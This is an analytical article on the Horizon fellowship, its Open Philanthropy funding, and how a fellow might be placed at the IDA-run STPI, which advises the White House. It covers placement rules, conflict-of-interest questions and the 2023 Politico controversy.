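# The Horizon Fellowship and the IDA Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI)

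## STPI and the founding of the Horizon fellowship, to 2022

The Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI) is a small research center near Washington that analyzes scientific and technical questions for the US government. Its main client is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. The nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) runs STPI under a federal contract. The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a separate nonprofit, started in 2022 with funding from Open Philanthropy. It selects and trains people who know about artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology or other emerging technologies, then pays them to work full time in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks.

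A Horizon fellow at STPI would be paid by a privately funded nonprofit while working at an institute that taxpayers fund to give the White House disinterested advice. The position could be useful to someone worried about the risks of AI, because it is close to executive-branch policy and provides access to information that outsiders don't get. That closeness would trouble people worried about donors' influence on AI policy.

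### What kind of body STPI is

STPI is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, an FFRDC meets a long-term research or development need that neither an agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. A university, nonprofit or company runs the center, and a federal agency sponsors it. The center's staff get more access to sensitive government data and suppliers' proprietary data than a normal contract allows. In return, the center must work in the public interest with objectivity and independence, avoid organizational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor.

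*Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service report (Gallo 2026), counted 41 of these centers as of February 2026. Most are laboratories, such as Los Alamos. Ten, including STPI, are "study and analysis centers", which provide advice. Because contractors run FFRDCs, many federal restrictions on pay and hiring don't apply. Gallo traces the model to a wartime belief that the government was too inflexible to recruit scientific talent directly.

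STPI spent $8.35 million on research in fiscal year 2025, down 30% from $11.95 million the year before, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* (2026). Only one other federally funded R&D center, which studies nuclear waste, spent less. All of STPI's money that year was federal, and $6.7 million of it came from the National Science Foundation (NSF).

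NSF provides most of STPI's funding and manages its contract, but the institute mainly serves the White House and puts OSTP's priorities first. (IDA calls OSTP the "primary sponsor", although under the purchasing rules the sponsor is the agency that funds and manages the center, here NSF.) The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* treats the arrangement as indirect support for OSTP. That support is large relative to the size of the office. Congress appropriated $7.96 million for OSTP in fiscal year 2023, and STPI spent about $10 million on research in the same year, though some of that was for other agencies.

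The Institute for Defense Analyses' *Report to the President Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) describes how STPI uses the money. STPI meets often with OSTP's director and staff and works on many varied projects. Its researchers helped OSTP with its part in reviewing foreign investments for national security risks. They ran a one-day exercise, with participants from nine government agencies, on how the country might pool its supercomputers in an emergency. They estimated the cost of a new deep-sea drilling ship for NSF. They also gave technical and writing support to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, including on a report about using AI to speed up research. IDA's *About STPI* also lists work on the effects of federal investment in AI, the feasibility of a task force for a national AI research resource, and support for epidemic modeling.

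AI is one of many subjects on the list, and most of the AI work that IDA describes treats the technology as a research tool or an object of federal investment. Hardly any of it concerns the dangers of advanced AI. A specialist who came to STPI to work on catastrophic risk would need federal clients to ask about it.

Unlike an agency, STPI has no authority to make decisions. Its staff "are not directly involved in making policy", according to IDA's *Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI) Fellowship*; they supply analysis to the people who are. A privately funded think tank can choose its topics, raise money from donors and publish what it likes, whereas STPI mostly takes tasks from federal officials, and some of its results never become public. RAND's *A Report to the President*, which covers 2001 to 2003, when the RAND Corporation ran the institute, separates studies meant for publication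 from "analytic support" meant only for the client.

The second kind of work is hard for outsiders to trace, but it can matter. RAND recounts that in the 1990s the institute studied whether GPS should stay under military control and whether to charge users for it. According to RAND, the institute recommended joint civilian and military control and free signals, and the president's policy directive adopted the recommendations almost word for word. RAND is describing its own success, so its account deserves some skepticism, but it plausibly shows how a body with no formal power can shape a decision.

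STPI isn't entirely separate from private money either. IDA's *How to Sponsor STPI Research* invites state and local governments and nonprofits to commission suitable work, though the 2025 figures include no such money. However, a nonprofit paying for a study is different from one paying a person's salary, and the conflict-of-interest rule would bear on both.

### From the Critical Technologies Institute to IDA

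Accounts date STPI's founding to 1990, 1991 or 1992, and each year marks a step in the process. According to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Science and Technology Policy Institute*, Congress first provided for the institute in November 1990, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1991, under the name Critical Technologies Institute. Congress rewrote the provision in December 1991 and required a sponsoring agreement by February 1992. RAND began managing the institute that year.

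According to RAND, the original name reflected Congress's concern about the trade deficit and about foreign competitors overtaking American industry as the Cold War ended. The institute's first study was of the declining US machine-tool industry, but by the late 1990s OSTP was using it for much more than industrial competitiveness. In July 1998 Congress amended the law to give the institute its present name and widen its duties from critical technologies to science and technology generally. Its duties are to gather information on research trends at home and abroad, analyze the federal research portfolio, study options for keeping the country strong in science, and support presidential advisers and interagency committees when OSTP's director asks. The same amendment abolished the institute's operating committee, which had six senior agency officials as members and was chaired by OSTP's director.

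The statute also requires the institute to be either a nonprofit membership corporation or a separate entity under an organization that already manages another FFRDC. RAND and IDA both qualify to run it because they manage other FFRDCs.

In March 2003, the National Science Foundation (NSF) sought organizations to manage and staff the institute in a notice to potential bidders, *Science Technology and Policy Institute* (2003). RAND's management ended on November 30 of that year. HigherGov's copy of the federal contract record, *NSFOIA0408601*, dates IDA's award to December 3, after an open competition with three bids. NSF has since extended the ordering period to December 2028 and had committed about $175 million through the contract by early 2026.

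### STPI's own fellows

STPI has for years had its own fellows, who are unconnected to Horizon. Its Science Policy Fellowship is a two-year job for recent graduates. *IDA Science Policy Fellowship Program*, a University of Washington listing for students, lists US citizenship and a bachelor's degree from roughly the previous two years as requirements. Master's students and graduates can also apply. Applicants must be willing to undergo a security investigation and able to qualify for access to classified information.

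Candidates apply directly to STPI, and finalists spend a full day in interviews and group work in Washington. IDA excludes anyone with a PhD and describes the position as paid, full time and term-limited, with benefits. Fellows join project teams, where they review literature, analyze data, write memos and present findings to clients. They also meet OSTP staff. Many go on to graduate school.

Someone whose CV says "fellow, STPI" therefore most likely came through this program. Another organization would select and fund a Horizon fellow, who would often be further along in their career.

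### The hiring problem behind Horizon

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, traces the idea for the fellowship to his time at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He had trained as a political scientist and worked briefly as a contractor for the AI company OpenAI before joining the team that launched CSET in 2019. There he led research on the AI workforce and helped with hiring. In an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that some applicants knew the technology very well but were risky hires because they had no policy experience. He said it was often easier to teach policy people the basics of AI. He wanted to refer the technical applicants to programs where they could get a start in policy, but found few.

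This is the founder's account of the need for his organization, but few people dispute the shortage itself. Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which was sharply critical of Horizon's main funder, reported that critics and supporters alike attributed the growth of that funder's network to Washington's lack of staff with technical expertise. The American Association for the Advancement of Science and the nonprofit TechCongress were already placing technical people in government offices. Horizon added a focus on AI and biosecurity, and a particular source of money.

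Open Philanthropy had already funded CSET, giving it $55 million ahead of its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021, according to the Politico article. Zwetsloot has said he got to know the funder through CSET. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* notes that Horizon's senior director for programs had also worked there.

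### Open Philanthropy and effective altruism

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, distributes money that comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funds global health, scientific research, farm animal welfare, and work on what it calls global catastrophic risks, chiefly pandemics and advanced AI.

Open Philanthropy is closely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. The movement's interest in AI follows fairly directly from that aim. Limited money seems likely to do more good when spent on large problems that few people work on, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would be about as large as a problem can get. Many in the movement also hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority, which makes extinction even worse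 because it would also prevent every later generation from existing. Open Philanthropy has said it funds AI work because progress in the field could eventually bring very large changes to human civilization.

A person can accept the moral reasoning and still doubt that AI poses this kind of risk, or that the risk deserves attention ahead of harms already occurring. Critics raised those doubts in 2023.

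### A fellowship inside a funder

The program began as the Technology Policy Fellowship of its funder, Open Philanthropy, which invited applications in July 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The stated aim was to enlarge the community working on US policy related to the funder's "longtermism-motivated" work, especially on AI and biosecurity. Recent graduates could become junior fellows at think tanks for six months, renewable once. People with several years' experience could work in an executive-branch office, Congress or a think tank for up to two years in total.

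Applicants needed some expertise relevant to technology, loosely defined, and an aptitude for policy work, which depended more on personality and communication than on knowing how Congress operates. They also needed "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". They did not need to have worked in those areas before, as long as they were interested in doing so later. This was milder than a test of belief, but it made the funder's priorities a selection criterion. Whether Horizon screened for such views was disputed two years later.

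In January 2022, Open Philanthropy recorded $2,869,940 in funding for the 2022 class. This covered grants to fellows and to some of their hosts, as well as the cost of running the program, so the average of about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows is well above a fellow's salary.

Open Philanthropy also published profiles of the 15. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten went to think tanks, three to executive agencies and two to Congress, so fewer of the first class worked in government than later coverage might suggest. None went to STPI or any other part of IDA. Max Katz, who joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office and supported the Senate AI Caucus, had worked at the chipmaker NVIDIA and had a physics doctorate, which would have made him ineligible for STPI's own fellowship.

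The profiles give mixed evidence on how much the alignment criterion shaped the class. Three fellows had worked at research groups known for studying existential or long-term risks: Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Center on Long-Term Risk. But Michael Yang had studied algorithmic fairness and went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on equity in civic technology, a topic much closer to the concerns of the program's later critics. The profiles list jobs and degrees, so they can't show what the fellows believed.

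Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that Horizon's founders began this first round as "consultants to Open Phil" and ran the program that way until they had their own organization that could pay the fellows. He said the funder took no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. Zwetsloot similarly told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had never run a nonprofit and had no charity to receive the money, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate the project on a trial basis while he ran it independently.

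The 2021 announcement differs in that it is written throughout as Open Philanthropy describing its own program. The two accounts could both be true, since consultants often write in a client's name. Even so, having consultants choose the fellows gave the selection only limited independence, because the published criteria included the funder's interests.

Zwetsloot says the plan was always to set up a separate organization with Open Philanthropy as one of several funders. The Horizon Institute for Public Service became that organization in 2022, with launch grants from Open Philanthropy, and took over paying fellows directly. The class of 2022 overlapped with the change, so its 15 fellows are listed as Open Philanthropy fellows in the funder's records and as the first Horizon fellows in later accounts.

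## How Horizon places fellows, and what is known of STPI as a host

Since it began, Horizon has selected people, trained them, helped them find a host, and then paid them while the host directed their work. The cohort that starts in 2027 is partway through these steps. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* reproduces Horizon's call for that cohort.

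### From application to placement

Applications closed on August 30, 2026. Horizon chooses fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, and it planned to make most offers by the end of November. Training is remote and part-time from January to March 2027, so fellows can keep their jobs or finish their degrees. Fellows learn how the federal government works and practice skills such as memo writing, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy.

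Matching runs through April and May. Fellows decide which hosts to approach, while Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Most fellows get more than one offer, and Horizon puts its matching rate at nearly 100%. Placements usually begin in the summer. In a shorter notice about the same cohort, Horizon requires fellows to be able to start by August 2027.

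Fellows don't need policy experience, but they must have the right to work in the United States and be willing to live in the Washington area. Horizon now has three levels:

| Level | Typical background | First term | Base salary, 2027 cohort | Base salary, 2023 cohort | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years of full-time work, no PhD | 6 months | $78,000 | $70,000 | Think tanks only |
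| Fellow | 3 or more years of relevant work, or a PhD | 12 months | $130,000 | $105,000 | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |
| Senior fellow | 12 or more years of work, with extensive leadership experience | 12 months | $190,000 or more | No such level | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |

Everyone in the 2027 cohort also gets $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving. Fellows may be able to serve a second term, for a maximum of two years in total. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that a fellow could spend the first year at a think tank and the second in government, or the reverse.

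The 2023 salaries come from Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, which set out the terms for the second cohort. The middle salary has since risen by about 24%. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that he didn't want to pay so much that the program attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. The new senior level seems a bigger change than the raise. Horizon expects senior fellows to lead work streams and advise senior decision-makers, so each could have much more influence than a recent graduate at a think tank. Horizon also runs the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places experienced professionals in executive-branch offices as quickly as possible.

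Fellows in all tracks now follow the same training program. In the 2023 cohort, congressional fellows instead trained full time in Washington for three weeks with a partner organization. The first two cohorts had 15 and 20 fellows, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Horizon now counts more than 100 fellows and alumni.

The advertised criteria have also become clearly looser. Asked in 2021 how the fellowship differed from older ones, the program's staff wrote in *AMA The New Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* that they were "particularly excited" to support people who shared the funder's focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies. For the 2023 cohort, Open Philanthropy sought interest, experience or expertise relevant to those long-term effects. In its 2027 call, Horizon drops the long-term language and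 asks for subject knowledge and a wish to work in public service. These advertisements don't show how selectors weigh one applicant against another.

Horizon describes fellows' work as "fully supervised and directed by their host organization". That is probably accurate about who assigns tasks, but fellows and Horizon also shape the work. Fellows choose which offices to pursue, and Zwetsloot said in 2023 that the fellow and the host decide the subject together. Horizon's influence comes earlier, when it decides whom to train and which fellows to introduce to which offices.

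### Outside pay in federal agencies

A criminal statute bars federal employees from taking outside pay for their government work. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets agencies borrow people who stay on another employer's payroll. Assignments last up to two years and can be extended by two more. In *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, says agencies may pay all, some or none of the cost.

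This law doesn't appear to let nonprofits such as Horizon pay fellows in Congress, although the Washington Examiner reported that it does so for both Congress and the administration. The definition of "Federal agency" in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* covers executive agencies, military departments, the courts and a few legislative bodies, including the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. It doesn't mention the House, the Senate, their committees or members' offices. OPM can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office isn't much like the Library of Congress. The implementing regulations, as of June 2026 in the eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, repeat the list and add no congressional offices.

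Even in agencies, the IPA is an awkward fit for Horizon. The agency must first certify that a nonprofit is eligible, based on evidence that one of the nonprofit's main functions is to provide advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. Horizon could plausibly meet that test. The person must also have already worked for the nonprofit for at least 90 days in a career position, which is a harder condition to meet because Horizon starts paying its fellows when their placements begin.

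OPM also says the program isn't a way to change careers and that agencies should not offer permanent jobs to people on assignment. But Horizon exists to start people on careers in public service, and advertises how many of its alumni stay. Its 2027 call doesn't name a legal authority for agency placements. It isn't clear whether Horizon has an arrangement that satisfies the 90-day rule, perhaps through another employer, or whether agencies rely on a different authority.

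If a fellow joins under the IPA, federal ethics law applies to that person directly. Such fellows may not take part in a matter in which they, or an organization they are connected with, have a financial interest. This rule could apply to a decision about grants for fellowship programs, but probably not to one about AI safety standards, because Horizon sells nothing that the standards would affect, even if its donors have views on them. Staff assigned under the IPA can lead projects but can't rate or discipline federal employees.

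Under an IPA agreement, the outside employer's one formal power is to end the assignment. It or the host organization may do so at any time, and the assignment ends automatically if the fellow stops working for the outside employer. Horizon could therefore withdraw a fellow, but it couldn't tell that fellow what to write.

### Congress and think tanks

Fellows in Congress work under the rules of their chamber. The Congressional Research Service's *Internships in Congressional Offices* (2022) describes a fellow as someone who works in an office temporarily, usually through an established program and often with pay from a sponsor. Congressional offices hosted such fellows long before Horizon existed.

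The Senate allows such fellowships if they mainly serve the fellow's education rather than the office's official work. The supervising senator decides whether they do, according to the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Guide for Administrators* (2021). The standard is generous because an office short of technical staff has a strong incentive to give a specialist official work and call it educational.

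Senate Rule 41, printed in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, requires supervisors to report anyone who works for more than four weeks on pay from outside the government. Supervisors give the sponsor's name and address and the amount of pay on the committee's form, *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025). Offices file it with the Senate's Office of Public Records at the start and end of a fellowship and every quarter in between. After 90 days of full-time work, the fellow must also follow the Senate's code of conduct.

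Senate fellows may not handle issues related to the interest of the "individual company or industry" that funds them, according to the rule quoted in *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The House standard, which POGO quotes in *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, is broader and rules out duties that bring any direct or indirect benefit to the sponsoring organization, apart from broadening the fellow's knowledge. But POGO found that the House had no matching requirement to disclose a fellow's pay, and has also reported that the House kept no records on fellows. The Committee on House Administration's *Committees' Congressional Handbook* (2026) lists fellows under "Staff not employed by the House".

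The House rule has stricter wording, though the Senate has better documentation. Both rules are easier to apply to a company that lends an employee to a committee regulating its products than to a nonprofit that takes no policy positions but gets money from donors with strong views on AI. The Senate rule, read literally, might not cover Horizon, because Horizon is neither a company nor an industry.

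Think tanks are private organizations and can agree with an outside sponsor to host a fellow the sponsor pays. Some publicize the arrangement, so readers of a fellow's work can find out who sponsored the fellow. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, identifies Eric Gomez as a former fellow who worked on AI and nuclear weapons after more than nine years at the Cato Institute (*Horizon Institute Fellow*). It also identifies Jack Titus, a former high school teacher, as a member of the second Horizon cohort whose interests included AI monitoring and export controls (*Fellow, AI Policy*).

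### No known Horizon fellow at STPI

No known public page lists a Horizon fellow at STPI. The evidence that STPI hosted none is strongest for the first cohort, because Open Philanthropy published that cohort's complete list of hosts, which includes neither STPI nor IDA.

The evidence is weaker for later cohorts. Horizon's 2027 call names seven past hosts, and STPI is not one of them, but Horizon presents these as examples from among dozens, so the omission doesn't rule out a placement. STPI's *Publications* lists each study's authors but not who paid them, so a Horizon fellow could appear there unlabeled. The 2027 fellows can't have been placed at STPI yet, because they don't start matching with hosts until April.

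The closest documented parallel to STPI is the RAND Corporation, which has hosted Horizon fellows and also manages federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). An organization that runs FFRDCs can evidently accept people whom Horizon pays. However, RAND also does research outside those centers, and it is unclear from accounts of its Horizon fellows whether they worked in them.

Fellows might also encounter STPI while working for one of its clients. The Institute for Defense Analyses lists the Department of Commerce and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) among those clients, and Horizon has placed fellows at both. A fellow at either agency could commission or read an STPI study, though no public account describes this happening.

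### What a placement at STPI would involve

There is no documented case of a Horizon fellow being placed at STPI, so the following analysis of how such a placement would work is based on the rules and STPI's ordinary practice.

A fellow's move from Horizon to STPI would be between two private bodies, so the IPA would not be its legal basis. The IPA covers moves between a federal agency and an outside organization, and an FFRDC counts as an outside organization, as an eligible nonprofit does. Horizon and IDA would need their own agreement, which would have to fit IDA's contract with NSF.

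Under the IPA, STPI can assign someone to an agency after employing them in a career position for 90 days, and FFRDCs on NSF's master list don't need case-by-case certification. STPI could in principle use this later to send an employee to OSTP. A fellow who stayed on Horizon's payroll would not be an STPI employee, so STPI couldn't send them this way.

STPI also doesn't fit neatly into any of Horizon's three tracks. If Horizon treated it as a think tank, junior fellows could apply, but STPI already recruits recent graduates itself. Horizon would therefore add more by supplying a specialist with a doctorate or several years in an AI lab. Fewer candidates might be eligible, since STPI would probably apply the citizenship and security requirements it sets for its own fellows.

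The work would start with a question from a federal client. A Horizon fellow would presumably join a project team, as STPI's own fellows do, and work on analyses that "support tasking from federal government policymakers", in the words of STPI's *What To Expect*. STPI's research staff would direct the study, and OSTP would decide what to do with it.

A fellow inside an agency is closer to the decision. Open Philanthropy described executive-branch fellows as editing policy documents, coordinating between agencies and briefing leaders. They can follow a proposal after the analysis is finished and argue for it in meetings. At a think tank, an experienced fellow might lead a project, publish under their own name and brief policymakers in both parties. The STPI fellow would have neither advantage, but their analysis would go to a White House office that had asked for it, whereas most think tank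 papers have no guaranteed reader of that kind.

The fellow would also have less control over the subject of their work. Someone hired for their knowledge of AI might spend months on something else, since STPI's studies for OSTP include one on how natural landscapes reduce hazards and another on gaps in wildfire science.

STPI would differ most from agencies and think tanks in how it handles conflicts of interest. At an agency under the IPA, ethics law binds the fellow personally. A think tank relies mostly on its own policies. At an FFRDC such as STPI, the duties of impartiality and disclosure fall on the organization. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, an organizational conflict exists when an organization's other activities or relationships leave it unable, or potentially unable, to give the government impartial advice. An analyst's salary from a donor-funded nonprofit is a relationship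 of this kind, and IDA would have to decide whether it might impair the advice.

Suppose OSTP asked STPI to compare ways of regulating advanced AI. IDA would have a good argument for letting a Horizon fellow work on the study. Horizon takes no policy positions, Zwetsloot has said it refuses money from donors who want to influence particular policy outcomes, and the fellow would be one member of a supervised team. But Horizon wrote and enforces that donor policy itself, and its largest early funder has a declared interest in how the government handles AI. A careful manager could reasonably disclose the arrangement to NSF and OSTP and keep the fellow off the study. That would defeat much of the purpose of the placement, since an AI specialist would be most useful on the studies with the greatest risk of conflict of interest.

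NSF, as the study's sponsor, could know who paid the fellow even if readers of the finished study did not. If the study stayed unpublished, outsiders could not check the analysis or who had paid for the analyst's time.

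## The October 2023 Politico report and the replies

On October 13, 2023, while senators were working out how to regulate AI, Politico published an article by Brendan Bordelon about Horizon's fellows and their original funder, Open Philanthropy. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He also quoted critics who thought the arrangement was improper or drew attention away from more urgent problems.

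### What Politico found

The Senate placements attracted the most attention. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was relying on three senators to help him develop AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. Each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat on the Judiciary Committee who had recently announced plans for licensing AI, and his fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

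Bordelon found other current and former fellows at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on the staffs of the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, and at think tanks including RAND and CSET. His list combines current and former fellows, so it is better evidence of how widely Horizon had placed people than of how many worked in each place that October.

The article names neither STPI nor IDA. Open Philanthropy's 2021 application page for the program's first cohort listed OSTP, offices within the Defense Department, and offices within the National Science Foundation (NSF) as examples of executive-branch hosts. OSTP is STPI's main client, and NSF is its main funder. None of the first 15 fellows went to OSTP or NSF.

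### From salaries to decisions

In their published replies, Horizon and Open Philanthropy disputed what the placements meant, not where the fellows worked. Politico's headline described a network of advisers taking over Washington, and some of the retellings went further. In a Fortune newsletter, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence" and treated the fellowship as a Silicon Valley operation. *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, in the right-wing magazine The New American, attributed the effort to companies seeking policy "favorable to their bottom line", although a philanthropy was paying for the policy staff.

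For a fellow's salary to change a senator's decision, the funder must care about the subject, as Open Philanthropy openly did. The fellow must also share the funder's outlook or feel some pressure to act on it, and the office must take the fellow's advice and do something it wouldn't otherwise have done. Bordelon had good evidence that the funder cared and some evidence about the fellows' outlook, but he didn't identify a bill or vote that changed because of a Horizon fellow.

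The pattern of placements also has an innocent explanation. Senators who already work on AI have the most reason to want an AI specialist, and specialists have the most reason to approach those senators. Heinrich helped found the Senate AI Caucus in 2019, two years before the fellowship took its first applications. Fellows would probably have ended up in offices like his whether or not anyone hoped to steer legislation.

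Even an office that had chosen AI as a priority on its own could depend on a fellow for important details, such as which systems a rule should cover. Open Philanthropy listed drafting legislation, preparing for hearings and building coalitions among the likely duties of congressional fellows. So the fellows had opportunities to influence policy, though the article doesn't show what they did with them.

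Blumenthal's licensing plan does not show that a fellow who had just left OpenAI influenced him, even though the company favored licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked for licensing of powerful AI systems at a Senate hearing that Blumenthal chaired in May 2023, so the senator had heard the idea directly from him.

### Conflict of interest

Tim Stretton, who directed congressional oversight work at the Project On Government Oversight, said fellows shouldn't work on policies in which their funder has an interest. The Washington Examiner later quoted him describing the AI industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress".

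Stretton's principle is easy to defend, because a staff member whose salary comes from an outside body may hesitate to recommend something that body would dislike, even if nobody asks for a favor. His description of the funder is less convincing. Open Philanthropy gives grants and doesn't sell AI, though it has ties to companies that do. It committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Politico reported that it had significant connections to Anthropic, another leading AI company. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, added that Altman had led a fundraising effort for Asana, the software company that Dustin Moskovitz co-founded. These ties are a reason to ask whether the funder's views on regulation are disinterested, but they don't make Horizon's fellows employees of the AI industry.

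Remco Zwetsloot answered many of these criticisms in his interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy about seven weeks after the article. He said Horizon had always had a "really hands-off relationship" with Open Philanthropy, and that fellows and their hosts set the agenda. He also argued that society can't rely only on companies to govern important technologies, and that government struggles to do its part because it lacks talent and independent expertise.

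The second argument is the better answer to Stretton. A Senate office without its own specialist has to get technical advice elsewhere, and companies are eager to supply it. According to Lazzaro, five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. The comparison is rough, because a person working inside an office may have more effect than a well-paid lobbyist outside it. Still, it suggests that removing the fellows could leave offices more dependent on industry.

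Congress needs specialists, but it could hire them itself, which would remove the conflict of interest. Zwetsloot agreed that government needs this expertise permanently in-house and that fellowships alone are not a long-term solution.

The Chronicle also asked Zwetsloot about fellows who came directly from large AI companies. He replied that former employees don't necessarily support their old employers and that some are quite critical because of what they saw there. That is plausible, and former employees may also know which of a company's claims to doubt. But the Senate's rule on fellows paid by outside organizations concerns the interests of whoever funds them, so it offers little protection against loyalty to a previous employer.

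### Hidden sponsorship

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, raised the problem of hidden sponsorship. Someone who meets a "Horizon fellow" in a Senate office can't tell from the title that the fellow's funding came from Open Philanthropy. The Senate's disclosure form may not show this either, because an office can truthfully name Horizon as the sponsor without listing Horizon's donors.

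Lazzaro's word "covertly" nevertheless overstates the secrecy. Open Philanthropy had published its grant for the first cohort, with each fellow's name and host. Horizon's website listed the past jobs of Blumenthal's fellow, including the one at OpenAI. A determined reader could have traced the funding, but a constituent or lobbyist dealing with Blumenthal's office would have had little reason to try.

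Horizon's continuing dependence on its first funder was harder to determine. Zwetsloot said Horizon now had to raise money from a wide range of sources. The Chronicle named two other supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, but did not report how much either gave. Two more donors don't establish much independence if one funder still covers most of the budget.

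### Distant catastrophe and present harms

Some critics in Politico's report were less concerned about the payments than about the ideas they thought came with them. Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing at the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, worried that talk of AI threatening human survival was drawing attention away from existing problems. Venkatasubramanian had worked at OSTP, where he helped write the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a 2022 White House document on discrimination, privacy and other harms from automated systems.

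Their argument depends on Congress having time for only so many hearings and bills. A senator who spends a year on hypothetical superhuman systems may never get to the software that screens job applicants. Companies might welcome a focus on future systems, since rules about those cost them less today than rules about products they already sell.

The two agendas don't always compete, however. A requirement that developers let outsiders test their models could expose discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities. The objection is strongest where policymakers must choose, for instance between a bill on biased hiring software and one on future models.

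Zwetsloot pointed to the range of work that fellows did. One had helped run the Department of Health and Human Services' program for free COVID tests and masks. Others worked on auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa, and biotechnology research in Russia. Auditing AI for equity is close to what Raji and Venkatasubramanian wanted more of, so the fellowship didn't exclude it. But a few examples can't show what the typical AI fellow worked on or what the fellows in the Senate offices advised.

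In the discussion thread *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, one effective altruist complained that critical articles about the movement often ignored its work on present-day problems and read as though the writer hadn't spoken to its members. Another participant thought the point about conflicts of interest was reasonable. The complaint about coverage is fair because the movement also funds global health and animal welfare, but those causes are a weak answer to concerns about a fellowship that specialized in AI and biosecurity.

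### Licensing and the large AI companies

Raji also objected to licensing, which could protect the leading companies from competitors even though it is meant to restrain them. Developers who needed government permission to build or release powerful AI would have to pay for lawyers, tests and paperwork, and a company with billions of dollars can absorb those costs more easily than a start-up or a university laboratory can.

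This problem is common in regulation, and its seriousness depends on what the license covers. A license that applied only to the most expensive models would barely affect small developers, while one that covered ordinary software built on AI might drive many of them out. Supporters of licensing can also accept some loss of competition to prevent a catastrophe, but someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely will not think the loss is justified.

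Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, told Politico that Horizon was a separate organization. Zwetsloot said that Horizon is careful not to take policy positions. Those replies are relevant to the suspicion that the fellowship was a campaign for licensing, but not to Raji's economic argument. Her argument that licensing would entrench large companies doesn't depend on who pays Senate staff.

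### Did the fellowship select for beliefs?

When the Chronicle asked Zwetsloot whether Open Philanthropy's position biased fellows against short-term needs, he mostly talked about the funder's distance from the program and said that Horizon doesn't "impart policy positions on fellows". But a program could still favor a view by picking people who already hold it. Zwetsloot said Horizon wanted humble fellows with a variety of perspectives, and Levine said Open Philanthropy was not actively involved in screening them.

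The best check on these statements is the August 2022 recruitment call, which produced the 2023 cohort that was starting work in the months before Politico's article. Open Philanthropy, which still issued the call under its own name, sought applicants sufficiently aligned with its priorities in AI, biosecurity and other global risks, as well as people with an aptitude for policy and some relevant expertise. The alignment criterion was broader than in Open Philanthropy's call the previous year, which had used the word "longtermist", but it still concerned alignment with the funder.

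Other parts of the 2022 call favored a more varied group. It encouraged people from underrepresented backgrounds to apply and favored applicants who could work with people they disagreed with. According to the accompanying application page, applicants could have relevant expertise instead of an interest in the long-term effects of technology, so a machine learning engineer with no particular opinion about extinction could have qualified, at least under the written criteria.

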